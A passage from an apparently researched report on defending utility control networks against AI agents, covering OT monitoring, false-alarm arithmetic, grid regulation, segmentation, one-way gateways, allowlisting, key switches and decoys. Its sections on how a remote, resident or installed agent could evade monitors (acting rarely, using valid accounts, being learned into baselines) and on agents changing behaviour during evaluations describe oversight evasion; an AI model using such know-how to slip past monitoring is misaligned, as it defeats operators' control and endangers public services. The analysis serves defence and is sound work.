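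Human approval is also the check that companies are most tempted to drop. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google first used an AI system to recommend settings for cooling its data centres. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the system apply them itself. A local control system still checked each action against its own limits, and operators could take over at any time. At the water works, approval would mean 96 clicks a day, and an operator who clicks that often will probably stop reading. But operators do reject some recommendations. Eurelectric gives an acceptance rate of 70% to 85% for Enline's assistant, which is the supplier's figure and means that operators turn down at least 15%. Many of the rejected recommendations may be harmless, but without approval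 all of them would be carried out.

An off switch only works if someone is willing to use it. During the first 35 days at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. They were right to be unsure, because a new method and a fault can look alike from the control room. After four good years they have reasonably grown comfortable with it, but that probably also makes them slower to intervene.

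The long trial at Yokkaichi is good evidence about that controller, but the same trial would be weaker evidence about a language-model agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that such agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, so six months of sensible proposals under close review do not guarantee sensible actions afterwards. A supplier might also replace the underlying model after the trial, and the utility would then be relying on a different model's record.

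The account the assistant uses matters as much as its permissions. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that logs record an AI system under an identity distinct from any person's or machine's. If the water works let its assistant use an operator's login, the log would show that she had set the tank to 2.5 metres, and an engineer investigating the shortage would question her first.

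## What can operators see on their own networks?

A utility with well-placed sensors can see almost every command that crosses its control network, but only about half of industrial organisations have monitoring designed for such networks. About one in eight say they could track an intruder from the office network to the industrial equipment. An AI agent's chance of staying hidden therefore depends heavily on which utility's network it is in.

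### From a copy of the traffic to an alert

Most OT monitoring is passive, meaning it sends nothing to the equipment it monitors. A network switch, which connects the machines at a site, copies its traffic to a separate sensor. The sensor only receives data, so it doesn't interfere with the controllers, even if it malfunctions.

Software then decodes the messages. A general-purpose tool might show only that one computer sent 12 bytes to another. Software written for the industrial protocol can show that the SCADA server changed a tank's set point from 3.5 metres to 1 metre.

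Operators can use the same traffic to list their devices, because each message carries the addresses of its sender and receiver, and many also include the make and model. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton’s Grid* describes how Littleton, the small utility that Volt Typhoon had entered, now keeps its inventory this way. Josh DeTerra, an engineer at the utility, was especially pleased to see which addresses "should or shouldn't be talking to each other". A device that never sends anything, such as an idle modem, won't appear on the list.

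The software then builds a baseline by recording, over a few weeks, which machines communicate, how often and with which commands. After that, it raises an alert when it finds an unfamiliar device, contact between machines that had not communicated before, or a command to reprogram a controller when no maintenance is planned. Someone then has to find out whether an intruder, a contractor or a replacement part triggered the alert.

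A baseline also includes any intruder's traffic that was present while the software was learning. Volt Typhoon had been in Littleton's network for months before the first sensors went in, so a baseline learned from those sensors alone could have treated the group's connections as normal. A sensor also captures only the traffic that passes its switch. One at headquarters would miss traffic from a laptop plugged into a PLC at a pump house, or from a modem that connects the PLC directly to the internet. Such modem connections were the most common weakness in the attacks of July 2026.

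### Checking the readings against physics

Decoded traffic shows what a sensor reported, but not whether the report was true. Stuxnet took advantage of this by replaying old readings to the operators. A utility can catch some false readings by checking whether they are physically possible together. For a water tank with straight sides,

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area

Suppose a tank with a floor area of 100 square metres receives 50 cubic metres of water an hour and supplies 20. The level should rise by 30 centimetres in an hour. If the level reading doesn't change, the tank may have a leak, the sensor may be stuck, or somebody may be falsifying the data. Operators can't tell which from the calculation alone, but each is a good reason to send someone to look at the tank.

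An intruder who falsified all three readings consistently would pass this check. To detect this, the utility would need a measurement from outside the control network, such as the pump's electricity meter. A planner who compares pumping hours with the electricity bill already does a slow version of this.

Staff may also see a strange reading and not suspect an intruder. Dragos's *Launched* (2026), which summarises the security firm's annual review, reports that 30% of the firm's incident response cases began with operational trouble that the owners could not explain. It also reports that 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when such trouble should lead to a cyber investigation. These figures come from Dragos's customers, who may not be typical. But staff at the Saudi plant attacked with TRITON and at the smaller Polish heat plant also saw signs of trouble and did not suspect an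 intruder.

### Why operators are wary of scans and software on controllers

Office security teams rely heavily on two methods that give more detail than passive monitoring. They scan the network by querying every address to see which devices respond, and they install security software on each computer. A scan can find a device that has been silent for months, and the software can record which programs run on a computer.

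Querying devices on a control network can disrupt them. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack might disrupt operations. A defender's scan carries the same risk, since an old controller may stop responding when it receives a message it wasn't designed to handle. Security software is usually impractical on a PLC with 150 KB of memory. On larger machines, the manufacturer may refuse to provide support if the customer installs software the manufacturer has not tested.

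Dragos, which sells an alternative to IT security tools, goes too far when it claims in a white paper that these tools "cannot safely operate in OT networks". At the large Polish heat plant, security software on ordinary computers stopped the data-wiping program. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, a survey report for the SANS Institute (Christopher, 2025), lists security software on engineering workstations and servers among the tools in use, along with active queries where operators consider them safe.

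The restriction therefore applies mainly to the controllers. It matters less for finding a resident agent, because the agent would need a server or workstation, and security software can usually run on those.

### Why most alerts may be false

Even a very accurate monitoring system can produce mostly false alarms if intrusions are rare. Suppose a control network has *n* sessions a day, of which *r* belong to an intruder. (A session here is one continuous exchange between two machines.) If the system flags a share *d* of the intruder's sessions and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of alerts that are real is

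*r* × *d* ÷ (*r* × *d* + (*n* − *r*) × *f*)

As an illustration, take 50,000 sessions a day, 5 of them an intruder's, and a system that detects 99% of the intruder's sessions:

| False-alarm rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 5 | About 50 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 5 | About 5 | 50% |

If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, the first system would create about 18 hours of work a day and the second a little over three. An engineer who finds nothing wrong in ten out of eleven alerts will probably start to skim them.

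The detection rate matters less than one might expect. If the second system caught only half of the intruder's sessions, a third of its alerts would still be real, compared with 9% for the system that catches nearly everything but raises ten times as many false alarms. Missing half the sessions is also less serious when an intruder comes back every day. But the misses may not be independent, because a system that can't tell when a login is stolen may miss every session that uses it.

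Because traffic on a control network is regular, software can flag new connections there with few false alarms. Software that flagged everything new on an office network would flag most employees, but a new connection on a control network is unusual enough to be worth investigating.

A network of 100 devices has 4,950 possible pairs. If one device is a SCADA server that polls the other 99, and those 99 never contact one another, only 99 pairs, or 2%, are in normal use. An intruder who starts exploring from one of the field devices will almost immediately make a connection that has not been seen before, which operators could notice. Real plants have more connections than this, but most of the possible pairs should still be unused.

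Storms, plant start-ups and maintenance all create unusual traffic on these otherwise regular networks, often when staff have the least time to investigate it. An intruder who controls the SCADA server, as Sandworm did in 2022, can also reach the controllers over connections that are in use all day. The defender would then see no new pairs of devices communicating, and would have to detect the intrusion from the commands themselves.

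### How many operators monitor, and how quickly they notice

The SANS Institute's latest annual survey, published in November 2026, covers 696 people who work in industrial security. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 34% of their organisations had an OT incident in the past year, up from 22%. Only 13% claimed full visibility of an intrusion across both IT and OT, from the first break-in to the effect on equipment, the same share as a year earlier.

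In Christopher's 2025 report, only 49% of respondents had detection tools specific to OT, and 26% of those, or about one in eight of all respondents, called them highly effective. Adoption of such tools may have stalled after rising from 33% in 2019 to 52% in 2024 (SANS Institute, 2024).

*Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*, a summary of the 2025 results, reports critical detection gaps at Levels 2 and 3 of the Purdue model. These levels include the SCADA server and the historian, the machines most useful to an intruder.

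Dragos gives a similar figure for coverage, having found adequate monitoring of the OT network in 46% of its assessments. However, the company's web page for the same review, Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026), puts the share of OT networks with visibility at 30%. The two figures may measure different things, but Dragos doesn't explain the difference, so both are best treated as rough.

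Many operators don't have a complete list of their equipment, so they may not recognise a device that doesn't belong. *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk* (gHale, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 industrial security leaders by Honeywell, which sells OT security products. In that survey, 88% called their OT security programme mature, but only 21% had a complete inventory of their OT equipment. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another survey, in which 68% of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every connected asset.

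As for speed, Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that organisations caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours in the 2026 survey. Detection had become slower for the first time since SANS began to track it. The 2025 survey has a fuller breakdown:

| Time from break-in to detection, 2025 | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | 49% |
| 2 to 7 days | 14% |
| 8 to 30 days | 8% |
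| 1 to 6 months | 11% |
| 7 months or more | 6% |
| Unknown | 13% |

The slowdown may not be real. Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) and Zorz both put the earlier share at more than half, but Christopher's report gives 49%. Leaving out incidents of unknown length raises it to 56%, which may explain the discrepancy. The 2025 survey had 330 respondents, and its incident figures come from only about 70 organisations. With samples of this size, a fall from 49% to 41% could easily be chance.

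These figures don't mean that operators would find a quiet intruder within a day or so. Ransomware, which ends with a ransom demand, was among the most common kinds of incident in both surveys, and respondents could report only incidents that somebody had discovered. The 17% of cases that took more than a month are closer to what a persistent agent would attempt, and some lasted over a year.

Better monitoring seems to help. SANS found that dedicated OT platforms detected 38% of incidents in 2026, more than any other method, though 43% of respondents named budget as the main barrier to expanding detection. Dragos (2026) reports that organisations with comprehensive visibility detected and contained ransomware in OT in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos and Claroty, which sponsored the SANS survey, both sell such platforms. Organisations that can afford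 comprehensive visibility probably also have more staff and better procedures, so monitoring may account for only part of the difference.

### What the American grid standard requires

Security rules for the American grid used to focus on the perimeter of the control network. *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), an order from the federal energy regulator, FERC, explains that this left a gap because a trusted supplier or employee could bring a threat inside. Perimeter monitoring also can't detect an intruder who is already inside and moving between machines.

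CIP-015 requires utilities to monitor traffic inside the perimeter. The standard comes from NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid. Utilities must collect data on network activity, detect anomalies and evaluate them. They must keep the data on anything they judge anomalous and protect it from deletion or alteration, which matters because intruders often erase their traces, as Volt Typhoon did.

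The standard applies to systems according to how much harm their loss could do to the grid. It covers all high-impact systems, and those medium-impact systems that a computer outside the perimeter can reach over a two-way connection. In August 2026 FERC approved a second version, CIP-015-2, which adds the systems that control or log access to the protected networks and buildings. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, from a consultancy in this field, sets out the dates:

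| From 1 October | What utilities must monitor |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Networks inside the perimeter at control centres |
| 2029 | Access-control systems for those control centres |
| 2030 | Networks inside the perimeter at other medium-impact sites with an outside connection |
| 2031 | Access-control systems for those sites |

The first CIP-015 deadline is almost two years away and the last is nearly five. An intruder could therefore enter a substation today and stay longer than the nine months Volt Typhoon spent at Littleton before the standard required the utility to look for it.

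The standard also doesn't cover low-impact systems, or medium-impact systems without an outside connection. The second exclusion is reasonable for a remote agent, which would need a connection, but it means the standard wouldn't help operators find a resident agent or a program like Stuxnet on those systems. A system's rating can be wrong or out of date. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that FERC's auditors flagged shared control centres with a low-impact rating.

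In 2023, FERC asked for a standard that addressed the need for a baseline. NERC's *CIP-015-1* does not require one, but a documented baseline is one of several ways for a utility to show that it complies. NERC also left the meaning of "anomalous" to the dictionary, according to its *Consideration of Comments* (2024). This flexibility makes sense because control networks differ so much, but it also lets a utility comply with fairly weak detection.

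The rule on keeping data could matter most when an intruder stays for a long time. It requires a utility to keep data only on activity the utility has judged anomalous, and only until it has finished dealing with that activity. If a utility discovers after nine months that a trusted account was stolen, the traffic data from the first eight months may be gone because nobody thought the traffic was suspicious at the time. Dragos says that on control networks generally, the evidence of a command disappears once a machine has sent it, unless something was recording the traffic.

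Regulation may reduce the harm that incidents cause. In the 2025 SANS survey, regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the rate of financial losses and safety effects. Regulated sites also tend to be larger and richer, which may explain part of the difference.

### Large utilities and small ones

CIP-015 will widen the gap between large and small utilities. It applies only within the bulk power system, which is the high-voltage network and the generation that keeps it stable. Federal law excludes local distribution from that system. The standard therefore doesn't cover Littleton or the water utilities attacked in July.

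Staffing is the main difference between large and small operators. Keeping one person at a monitoring desk around the clock takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays and fall ill. A large power company can spread that cost across hundreds of substations, while a town's water department may have no full-time security employee. In the 2025 SANS survey, 57% of respondents had a security operations centre (a team that watches for attacks) that covered OT, and the few organisations with full visibility almost always had one.

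The surveys probably make small utilities look better than they are. Respondents work in industrial security, so a utility with nobody in that job is unlikely to be in the sample. Even in this group, 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay or seriously endanger their security work.

Small utilities can pay an outside firm to watch the alerts, as Littleton does. Littleton got its sensors through a government-funded American Public Power Association programme, which has awarded more than $14 million to 32 utilities, an average of over $400,000 each. The programme has reached fewer than 2% of the about 2,000 community-owned electric utilities in the United States.

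### Would an AI agent be easier to notice than a person?

Operators can probably detect an AI agent while it is exploring, provided that somebody is monitoring the network. Bursts of malformed requests, as in *PLCBench*, or of guessed passwords, as at the Monterrey water utility, are easy to spot. In Monterrey, the attacker's AI-written tools also copied data from several systems at once. A careful human attacker would avoid much of this activity, if only because it is tedious.

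An intruder that generates many sessions is much easier to find. In the illustration above, 5 of the 50,000 daily sessions belonged to the intruder, and with a 0.1% false-alarm rate only 9% of the alerts were real. If the intruder accounted for 500 of those sessions, about 91% of the alerts would be real, and an engineer would easily notice.

An agent's speed can make it easier to detect, but it also leaves defenders less time to act on an alert. An account that issues commands faster than anyone can type, or works for 20 hours without a break, is clearly not being used by the engineer it belongs to. But Booz Allen's agent reached the control network in minutes, while most of the organisations in the SANS survey took more than a day to detect an incident or didn't know how long they had taken. Slow detection matters a great deal in a quick attack but less with an agent that stays on the network,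 because the defender has many later chances to find it.

Some people expect agents to be harder to notice because they can work patiently. Harry Thomas of the security firm Frenos told Sabin that AI could map an industrial network quietly and without a human hacker's time constraints. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin said that agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. Both claims are plausible, but they are opinions from people in the security business, and Frenos's planning tests provide no evidence for or against them.

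If an agent did act rarely, with one session a week, only about one alert in 350 would be real at the same 0.1% false-alarm rate. The same is true of patient human intruders such as Volt Typhoon, which waited for years. An agent would have the advantage of needing almost nothing while it waited, whereas a human team must be paid and has other targets. But no published test has shown an agent acting this rarely for months in a monitored network.

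Valid accounts help human intruders and AI agents about equally. Dragos reports that in 56% of its penetration tests (authorized attacks on a client's network), the testers misused the network's own tools without triggering an alert. An agent therefore wouldn't need to be stealthier than a human tester to have a good chance of going unnoticed.

The agents' errors are the best evidence that agents are easier to notice, but also the most likely to go out of date, because developers are working hard to remove those errors. The regularity of control traffic gives a utility a more durable advantage, because it doesn't depend on which model the agent uses.

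That advantage is weakest against an installed agent, because the monitoring software will have learned the agent's connections as part of the baseline. The utility would have to examine the agent's decisions as well as its traffic to notice a change in its aims.

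## Which defences would limit an agent most?

Removing or tightly controlling outside connections to the control network would limit a remote agent most. Allowing only approved programs to run would do most against a resident agent, and limits built into the controllers and machinery would do most against an installed one. Much of the case for these defences is based on how they work and on past intrusions by people, because tests against AI agents have so far produced little evidence.

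### Taking equipment off the internet

The cheapest step is usually to disconnect control equipment from the public internet. If the PLC in a pump house has no public address, nobody can find it by scanning the internet. Disconnecting it closes one entry route for a remote agent and cuts the link of any agent already using that connection. This step would have blocked the most common kind of attack in July 2026, which targeted PLCs attached directly to cellular modems.

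The NCSC put this step first in the advice it issued on 1 December 2026, after two AI models had solved the Zero Energy range. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) lists three priorities:

- Remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it, and update what remains "within hours (rather than days)".
- Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor, and until then assume that intruders may already be inside.
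- Strengthen everything else with better logins, tested backups and rehearsed incident response.

NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* likewise names OT among the high-risk systems that organisations should keep off the internet.

The deadline of updating within hours applies to equipment that faces the internet, not to everything in a plant that plans its outages weeks ahead. A water company that puts its PLCs behind a gateway has to update the gateway quickly, and can often do so without stopping a pump. The gateway then becomes the obvious target, as the firewall was at Littleton.

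A utility can disconnect only the devices it knows about, so it would miss any modem that a supplier installed without documenting it. Moving equipment to a private network is also not enough if outsiders share that network. Intruders reached the smaller Polish heat plant through a shared private network.

### Segmentation and the buffer zone

Segmentation limits an intruder who is already in the office network. If the firewalls permit only the connections the plant needs, an agent that controls a planner's computer can query the copy of the historian in the buffer zone, but it has no permitted route to the SCADA server. Segmentation therefore blocks a remote agent's entry, and sometimes its link. It also makes it harder for a resident agent to bring in a large model or spread between zones.

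The best evidence comes from intrusions that Dragos investigated in 2025. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* says attackers moved quickly from entry to impact in flat networks, while in well-designed networks the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage". It attributes the difference to network structure, not to tools or staff. That probably overstates the effect of structure, because an operator that designs its network carefully is likely to do other things well too. But segmentation should still make an intruder easier to notice, since every attempt to cross a closed boundary results in a refused connection that staff can investigate.

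A configuration mistake can undo these defences. Zorz reports that this happened in Zero Energy, even though the NCSC had helped review the range's security design. Specialists made this mistake in a small test network, so a utility can make it in a large one that has grown for 20 years.

Accounts that work on both sides of a firewall are another weakness. Muncaster reports that in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey, theft of logins shared between IT and OT tied with ransomware as the most common type of incident, at 31%. If a firewall and a separate OT login each stopped 90% of intruders, and worked independently, 1% would get through. But a single stolen password defeats both if the firewall admits anyone with an engineer's account and the same password opens the SCADA server.

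Even perfect segmentation can't protect a plant that needs its office systems to run. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline. Ransomware hit its billing systems in 2021 but not its control equipment. The company still shut the pipeline down because it could no longer safely monitor or measure the flow.

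### One-way gateways

A unidirectional gateway is stricter than a firewall. A firewall filters messages using software rules, so a bad rule or a software flaw can let traffic through in either direction. In a typical gateway, the plant's side has a light source, the office's side has a light sensor, and an optical fibre joins them. The office side has no transmitter, so an agent there can't send a command back through the gateway, even with a stolen password.

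The historian can still send its readings out. An agent in the office network could see that the tank was at 3.5 metres, but could not change the level through the gateway. If the agent had already left a program inside the plant, that program might still send data out, but it could not receive new instructions. Like Stuxnet, it would have to rely on decisions made in advance.

A gateway protects only the connection it sits on. Stuxnet entered Natanz on a USB stick or an infected laptop, despite an earlier belief that old control systems were largely "hack proof", partly because they were separate from IT (CISA, *Defense in Depth*, 2016). Capra and colleagues report that at one global manufacturer, USB devices that insiders carried in accounted for 60% of the cyber incidents of unknown origin. Although this is only one company, the finding suggests that a plant with a gateway also needs rules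 about what people may plug in.

Some connections also have to carry traffic in both directions. A utility can't put a one-way gateway between its SCADA server and its pump houses, because commands have to reach the pumps. A supplier who repairs a turbine remotely needs a way in. One-way gateways suit connections that only send data out, such as the one from a power station to its head office. They have little effect on a resident agent or on an installed agent that runs on the plant's side.

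### Logins for staff and suppliers

Half of the incidents in the SANS Institute's 2025 survey began with an outside connection or remote access, though this figure comes from only about 70 organisations. Many utilities can't give up remote access, so they have to control it.

Suppose a supplier wants to examine a faulty pump. Under the approach in SANS Institute's *SANS 5 Critical Controls* (2023), the utility keeps a list of every remote connection and the systems it may reach, and opens access only on demand. The supplier's engineer logs in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key. She then connects to a jump host, a guarded computer that all remote sessions must pass through, and from there she can reach only the pump's PLC. The utility can watch the session and end it.

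A stolen password is much less useful to an agent if the utility requires a hardware key and opens the supplier's account only for short periods. If the account is open for four hours a month, the password works only about 0.5% of the time, and the agent still needs the key. It also becomes harder to keep access the way Volt Typhoon did, by repeatedly stealing current passwords.

Few operators do all of this. The SANS Institute reports that in the 2025 survey, 31% had no formal inventory of their remote access points. Only 23% made jump hosts mandatory, 13% fully recorded remote sessions and 8% required someone to approve each session in real time.

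There is some evidence that having a login helps AI agents attack networks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models tried to take over a defended office network, with and without a stolen employee login. Four models took full control in at least one version of the test, but only Anthropic's Claude Mythos did so without the login. Roughly two-thirds of the models reliably got into the network without it, so lacking the login mostly kept them from taking control once inside. According to Martin, reused logins also helped AI developers' models reach real systems during the summer's security tests.

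This advantage may not last. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th on its own, but it performed about as well as Claude Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness (software that connects a model to tools and memory). The test did not include OpenAI's Astra models.

A login check confirms who is connecting but doesn't limit what they do afterwards. An agent on an engineer's laptop could act once she has logged in. Many old controllers can't run authentication software, so anyone who gets past the jump host may be able to command them without a further check. An agent installed deliberately has a valid account, so the utility has to limit what that account can do.

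Most operators can't shut suppliers out, either. Zorz reports that 58% of respondents to the 2026 survey said their plants would be down within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared, and only 10% said they could carry on indefinitely. According to Muncaster, only a fifth had a fully working programme for managing risks from outside companies.

### Lists of permitted programs

A computer can be set to run only the programs on a permitted list, identifying each one by a digital fingerprint or its maker's signature. Ordinary antivirus software, by contrast, blocks only programs it recognises as harmful. Such a list is hard to maintain in an office, where people install new software all the time, but a SCADA server may run the same few programs for years.

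A list of approved programs can stop an agent from running on a water works' server. An intruder might still copy the model's weights onto the server, because they are only data. But the weights do nothing until a program loads them, and a water works has no reason to approve such a program. The list should also block a small back door that a remote agent leaves behind.

Allowlisting is much less effective against living off the land, because the intruder uses programs that are already on the list, as Sandworm did in 2022. A general-purpose scripting tool can be another gap, since it can run instructions that nobody has approved individually. Signature checks can also fail. Stuxnet's makers signed parts of it with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies, so Windows accepted those parts as genuine.

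Application allowlisting works on servers and workstations but is rarely available on PLCs. A utility that buys an AI assistant will put the assistant and its model software on the allowlist, so the list won't stop an installed agent. It may also help a resident agent if the approved software will load any model it is given.

### Key switches and program checks

Many PLCs have a physical switch, often with a key, that determines whether the controller accepts a new program. When the switch is in the "run" position, someone has to turn it by hand before changing the program. An agent can't do that, so the switch is one of the few defences that software can't get around, provided the manufacturer built it to work independently of the controller's software.

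A controller's key switch, when set to block programming, prevents an agent from hiding in the controller's program or altering it to cause harm later. At the Saudi plant attacked with the TRITON malware, staff had left the key on the safety controllers in the position that allows programming, although they could have turned it back at no cost.

An engineer who looks after 40 remote sites may leave their key switches in the "remote" position to avoid driving to each one. The switch also usually doesn't block ordinary commands, because the SCADA server needs to change set points. The agents in *PLCBench* succeeded by changing values, so a key switch might not have stopped them.

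Program checks cover some of what the switch doesn't. The utility stores an approved copy of each controller's program and regularly compares it with the one that is running. An agent needs its changes to survive maintenance, and these checks prevent that. The comparison should run on a separate, trusted machine, because Stuxnet altered the engineering software so that it showed engineers the original program. Even a reliable check finds a change only after it has been made, so a weekly comparison could leave it in place for up to seven days.

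### Safety systems and mechanical limits

An independent safety system limits the harm an agent can do, although it doesn't prevent the agent from persisting. The simplest kinds contain no computer. In the water works, an overflow pipe near the top of the tank carries away excess water whatever the PLC does, and a float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply can stop the pump when the water reaches 4.7 metres. A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, so a command can't keep it shut.

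These limits apply equally to remote, resident and installed agents, and to a tired human operator. They may also expose an agent, as the safety controllers eventually exposed the TRITON malware.

Mechanical limits are better at preventing excesses than shortages. An overflow pipe keeps a water tank from overfilling, but it can't refill the tank if an agent switches off the pumps. For an electricity or water company, a long interruption may be the most serious harm. Safety systems are also less independent when they share a network with the ordinary controls, as some now do.

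An attacker can stop a plant without touching a controller. Many of the most disruptive incidents of 2025 hit supporting systems, such as the servers that manage logins or run virtual machines, and left operators unable to monitor the process. Protecting each PLC would not have prevented this.

### What AI companies can do

The company that runs a model can refuse dangerous requests, monitor what its customers do and close accounts. These measures can cut off a remote agent's access to the model it runs on, wherever it has footholds. A water utility benefits without paying for these measures or knowing about them.

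AI companies disrupt attacks in this way, as Anthropic's reports show, but their safeguards are uneven. In Booz Allen's test, a general-purpose OpenAI model refused a task that required stealth, but a version tuned for security work carried out the same task. Booz Allen concludes that a refusal in one setting is weak evidence of what the same model will do in another. Attackers can also use a key stolen from a customer, as suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters did.

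These measures don't work on open-weight models running on private computers, because the developer has no account to close and anyone with the model file can try to remove its safeguards. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the cyber abilities of today's best models during 2027. Booz Allen's harness experiment suggests that weaker models with good supporting software could become dangerous sooner.

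Account closures give utilities some time, perhaps a year, to improve their defences. If a rogue agent stays on its developer's machines, the developer's monitoring will remain one of the best defences, because the developer can switch the agent off.

### Booz Allen's decoys

Booz Allen reported in September 2026 that its "counter-AI playbooks" had cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95%. The playbooks rely on deception. Defenders place decoy passwords, files and services around a network and decide in advance what should happen when an attacker uses one. Some decoys lure an agent away from real systems, while others waste its time or feed it misleading information.

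Sant-Miller's *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries* gives the fullest description of the test (Booz Allen writes "SI" for AI). Booz Allen built attackers from several AI models and several harnesses, and gave each run two hours in a controlled network. It counted a run as successful if the attacker reached its goal, such as gaining full access or stealing data. It compared networks with no deception, networks with simple decoys, and networks with full deception playbooks that also triggered security controls. The attackers succeeded less often as the deception became more elaborate. In separate live scenarios, defenders began to contain an attacker within seconds after it touched a decoy.

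The idea is promising, but the 95% is weak evidence for a utility:

- It describes the best configuration, and Sant-Miller gives neither the number of runs nor the success rate without deception. If no attacker had succeeded in 20 runs, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.
- Two hours is very short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a two-hour limit would have counted all of its successes as failures, with no decoys at all. A decoy that merely delays an agent looks like complete protection in such a test, but an agent that means to stay for months can afford the delay.
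- Sant-Miller mentions no industrial equipment.
- Booz Allen sells the method as a product, Vellox Labs Guile, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out that nobody has independently verified the figure.

An independent test with active defenders, such as those planned for future AISI ranges, would be much better evidence.

Decoys might work better in a control network than in an office, because nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a PLC that controls nothing, so almost every alert from one would deserve attention. In a network with 100 real devices and 10 identical-looking decoys, an intruder who contacts 20 devices at random has about a 12% chance of missing every decoy. The chance rises to 75% for an intruder who contacts only 3. Decoys are therefore good for catching an agent that is exploring, but are unlikely to catch an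 installed agent that already knows which equipment it needs.

Automatic isolation is harder to transfer from office networks to industrial ones. Isolating an office computer within seconds inconveniences one employee, but isolating a SCADA server could leave operators unable to monitor the process. A plant might let decoys raise alarms immediately but have a person decide whether to disconnect anything.

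### Is prevention enough?

The SANS Institute recommends five controls for industrial systems, which SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* also lists as the main call to action for security teams:

1. An incident response plan written for the plant and its physical risks.
2. A defensible architecture, meaning segmentation and no equipment exposed to the internet.
3. Monitoring that understands industrial protocols.
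4. Secure remote access.
5. Vulnerability management based on risk, in which staff decide whether to fix a flaw, reduce its effect or watch for attempts to use it.

Dragos cites these controls to support its view that prevention alone is becoming less effective against AI-assisted attackers, though it still considers firewalls, segmentation, password changes and updates necessary. Robert M. Lee, a co-founder of Dragos, helped write the SANS paper, so the two sources are not independent, and Dragos sells the third control. But the NCSC, which has nothing to sell, also asks in its December advice whether an organisation can detect suspicious activity, isolate a system and recover it.

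A simple model shows how prevention and detection compare. Suppose that in each month an intruder has a chance *e* of getting into a clean network, and that defenders have a chance *p* of finding and removing an intruder who is inside. Over a long period, the share of the time that the network has an intruder in it is

*e* ÷ (*e* + *p*)

| Chance of entry per month | Chance of removal per month | Share of time with an intruder inside |
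|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 17% |
| 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 2% |

The percentages are invented, but in this model, making entry ten times harder reduces the time an agent spends in the network by exactly as much as making removal ten times more likely. A utility should therefore improve whichever is cheaper. For a utility with exposed modems and factory passwords, that is probably prevention. For one that already has good firewalls but no monitoring, it is monitoring, as Dragos argues.

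The model measures how long an intruder stays but leaves out how much harm it does. Monitoring may come too late to stop an agent that acts within minutes, as Booz Allen's did in the laboratory, and prevention and mechanical limits matter more in that case. If an agent waits, defenders get another chance to find it each month.

### What utilities can afford

Old equipment is the most common obstacle to stricter access controls in OT. Capra and colleagues, who work for Booz Allen, report a survey of more than 100 American federal officials involved in IT and cyber security. Asked for their two biggest barriers to introducing such controls, 56% named old systems that can't support modern security, 44% named divided responsibility between IT, OT and outside operators, and 37% named a shortage of staff who understand both industrial operations and security. Control equipment can stay in service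 for 30 years, so a utility that waits for replacements may wait for decades. In the meantime, it can put a firewall or jump host in front of a controller that lacks modern security.

Utilities also need to test whether their defences work, but testing can interrupt service. A simulated attack on a live controller might stop a pump. Large companies can test on spare equipment or during planned outages, but a small utility may have no spare PLC and no one to run the test. Only 14% of the industrial security leaders in the 2026 SANS survey reported routine technical testing, though the sample of leaders was small.

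The same problem limits how far defenders can automate their work. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent can fail many times with little consequence, but a defender's agent that installs a faulty update on a SCADA server may cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

Some of the most useful steps need little equipment. A town's water department can remove an unnecessary modem, change a factory password, turn a controller's key switch to "run" and ask its supplier which connections are still open. These steps mainly take staff time, which small utilities often lack. Monitoring, one-way gateways and a redesigned network cost far more, and Littleton had government funding for its sensors.

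In 2026 the White House, AI companies, and a foundation involving Accenture, Dragos and SANS also had support programmes for utilities. Free software or access to an AI model would help a utility that already has a security team, but a utility with no security employee first needs somebody to visit its pump houses, find the modems and come back when something breaks.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Condition removed | Form of agent limited | Strength of evidence |
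|---|---|---|---|
| Taking devices off the internet | Entry, sometimes the outside link | Remote | Strong: exposed devices were the main target in July 2026 |
| Segmentation and a buffer zone | Entry, sometimes the link; also aids discovery | Remote, and the spread of a resident agent | Moderate: intrusions investigated by Dragos, without figures |
| Unidirectional gateway | Commands over that connection | Remote | Strong for the hardware itself, but other routes remain |
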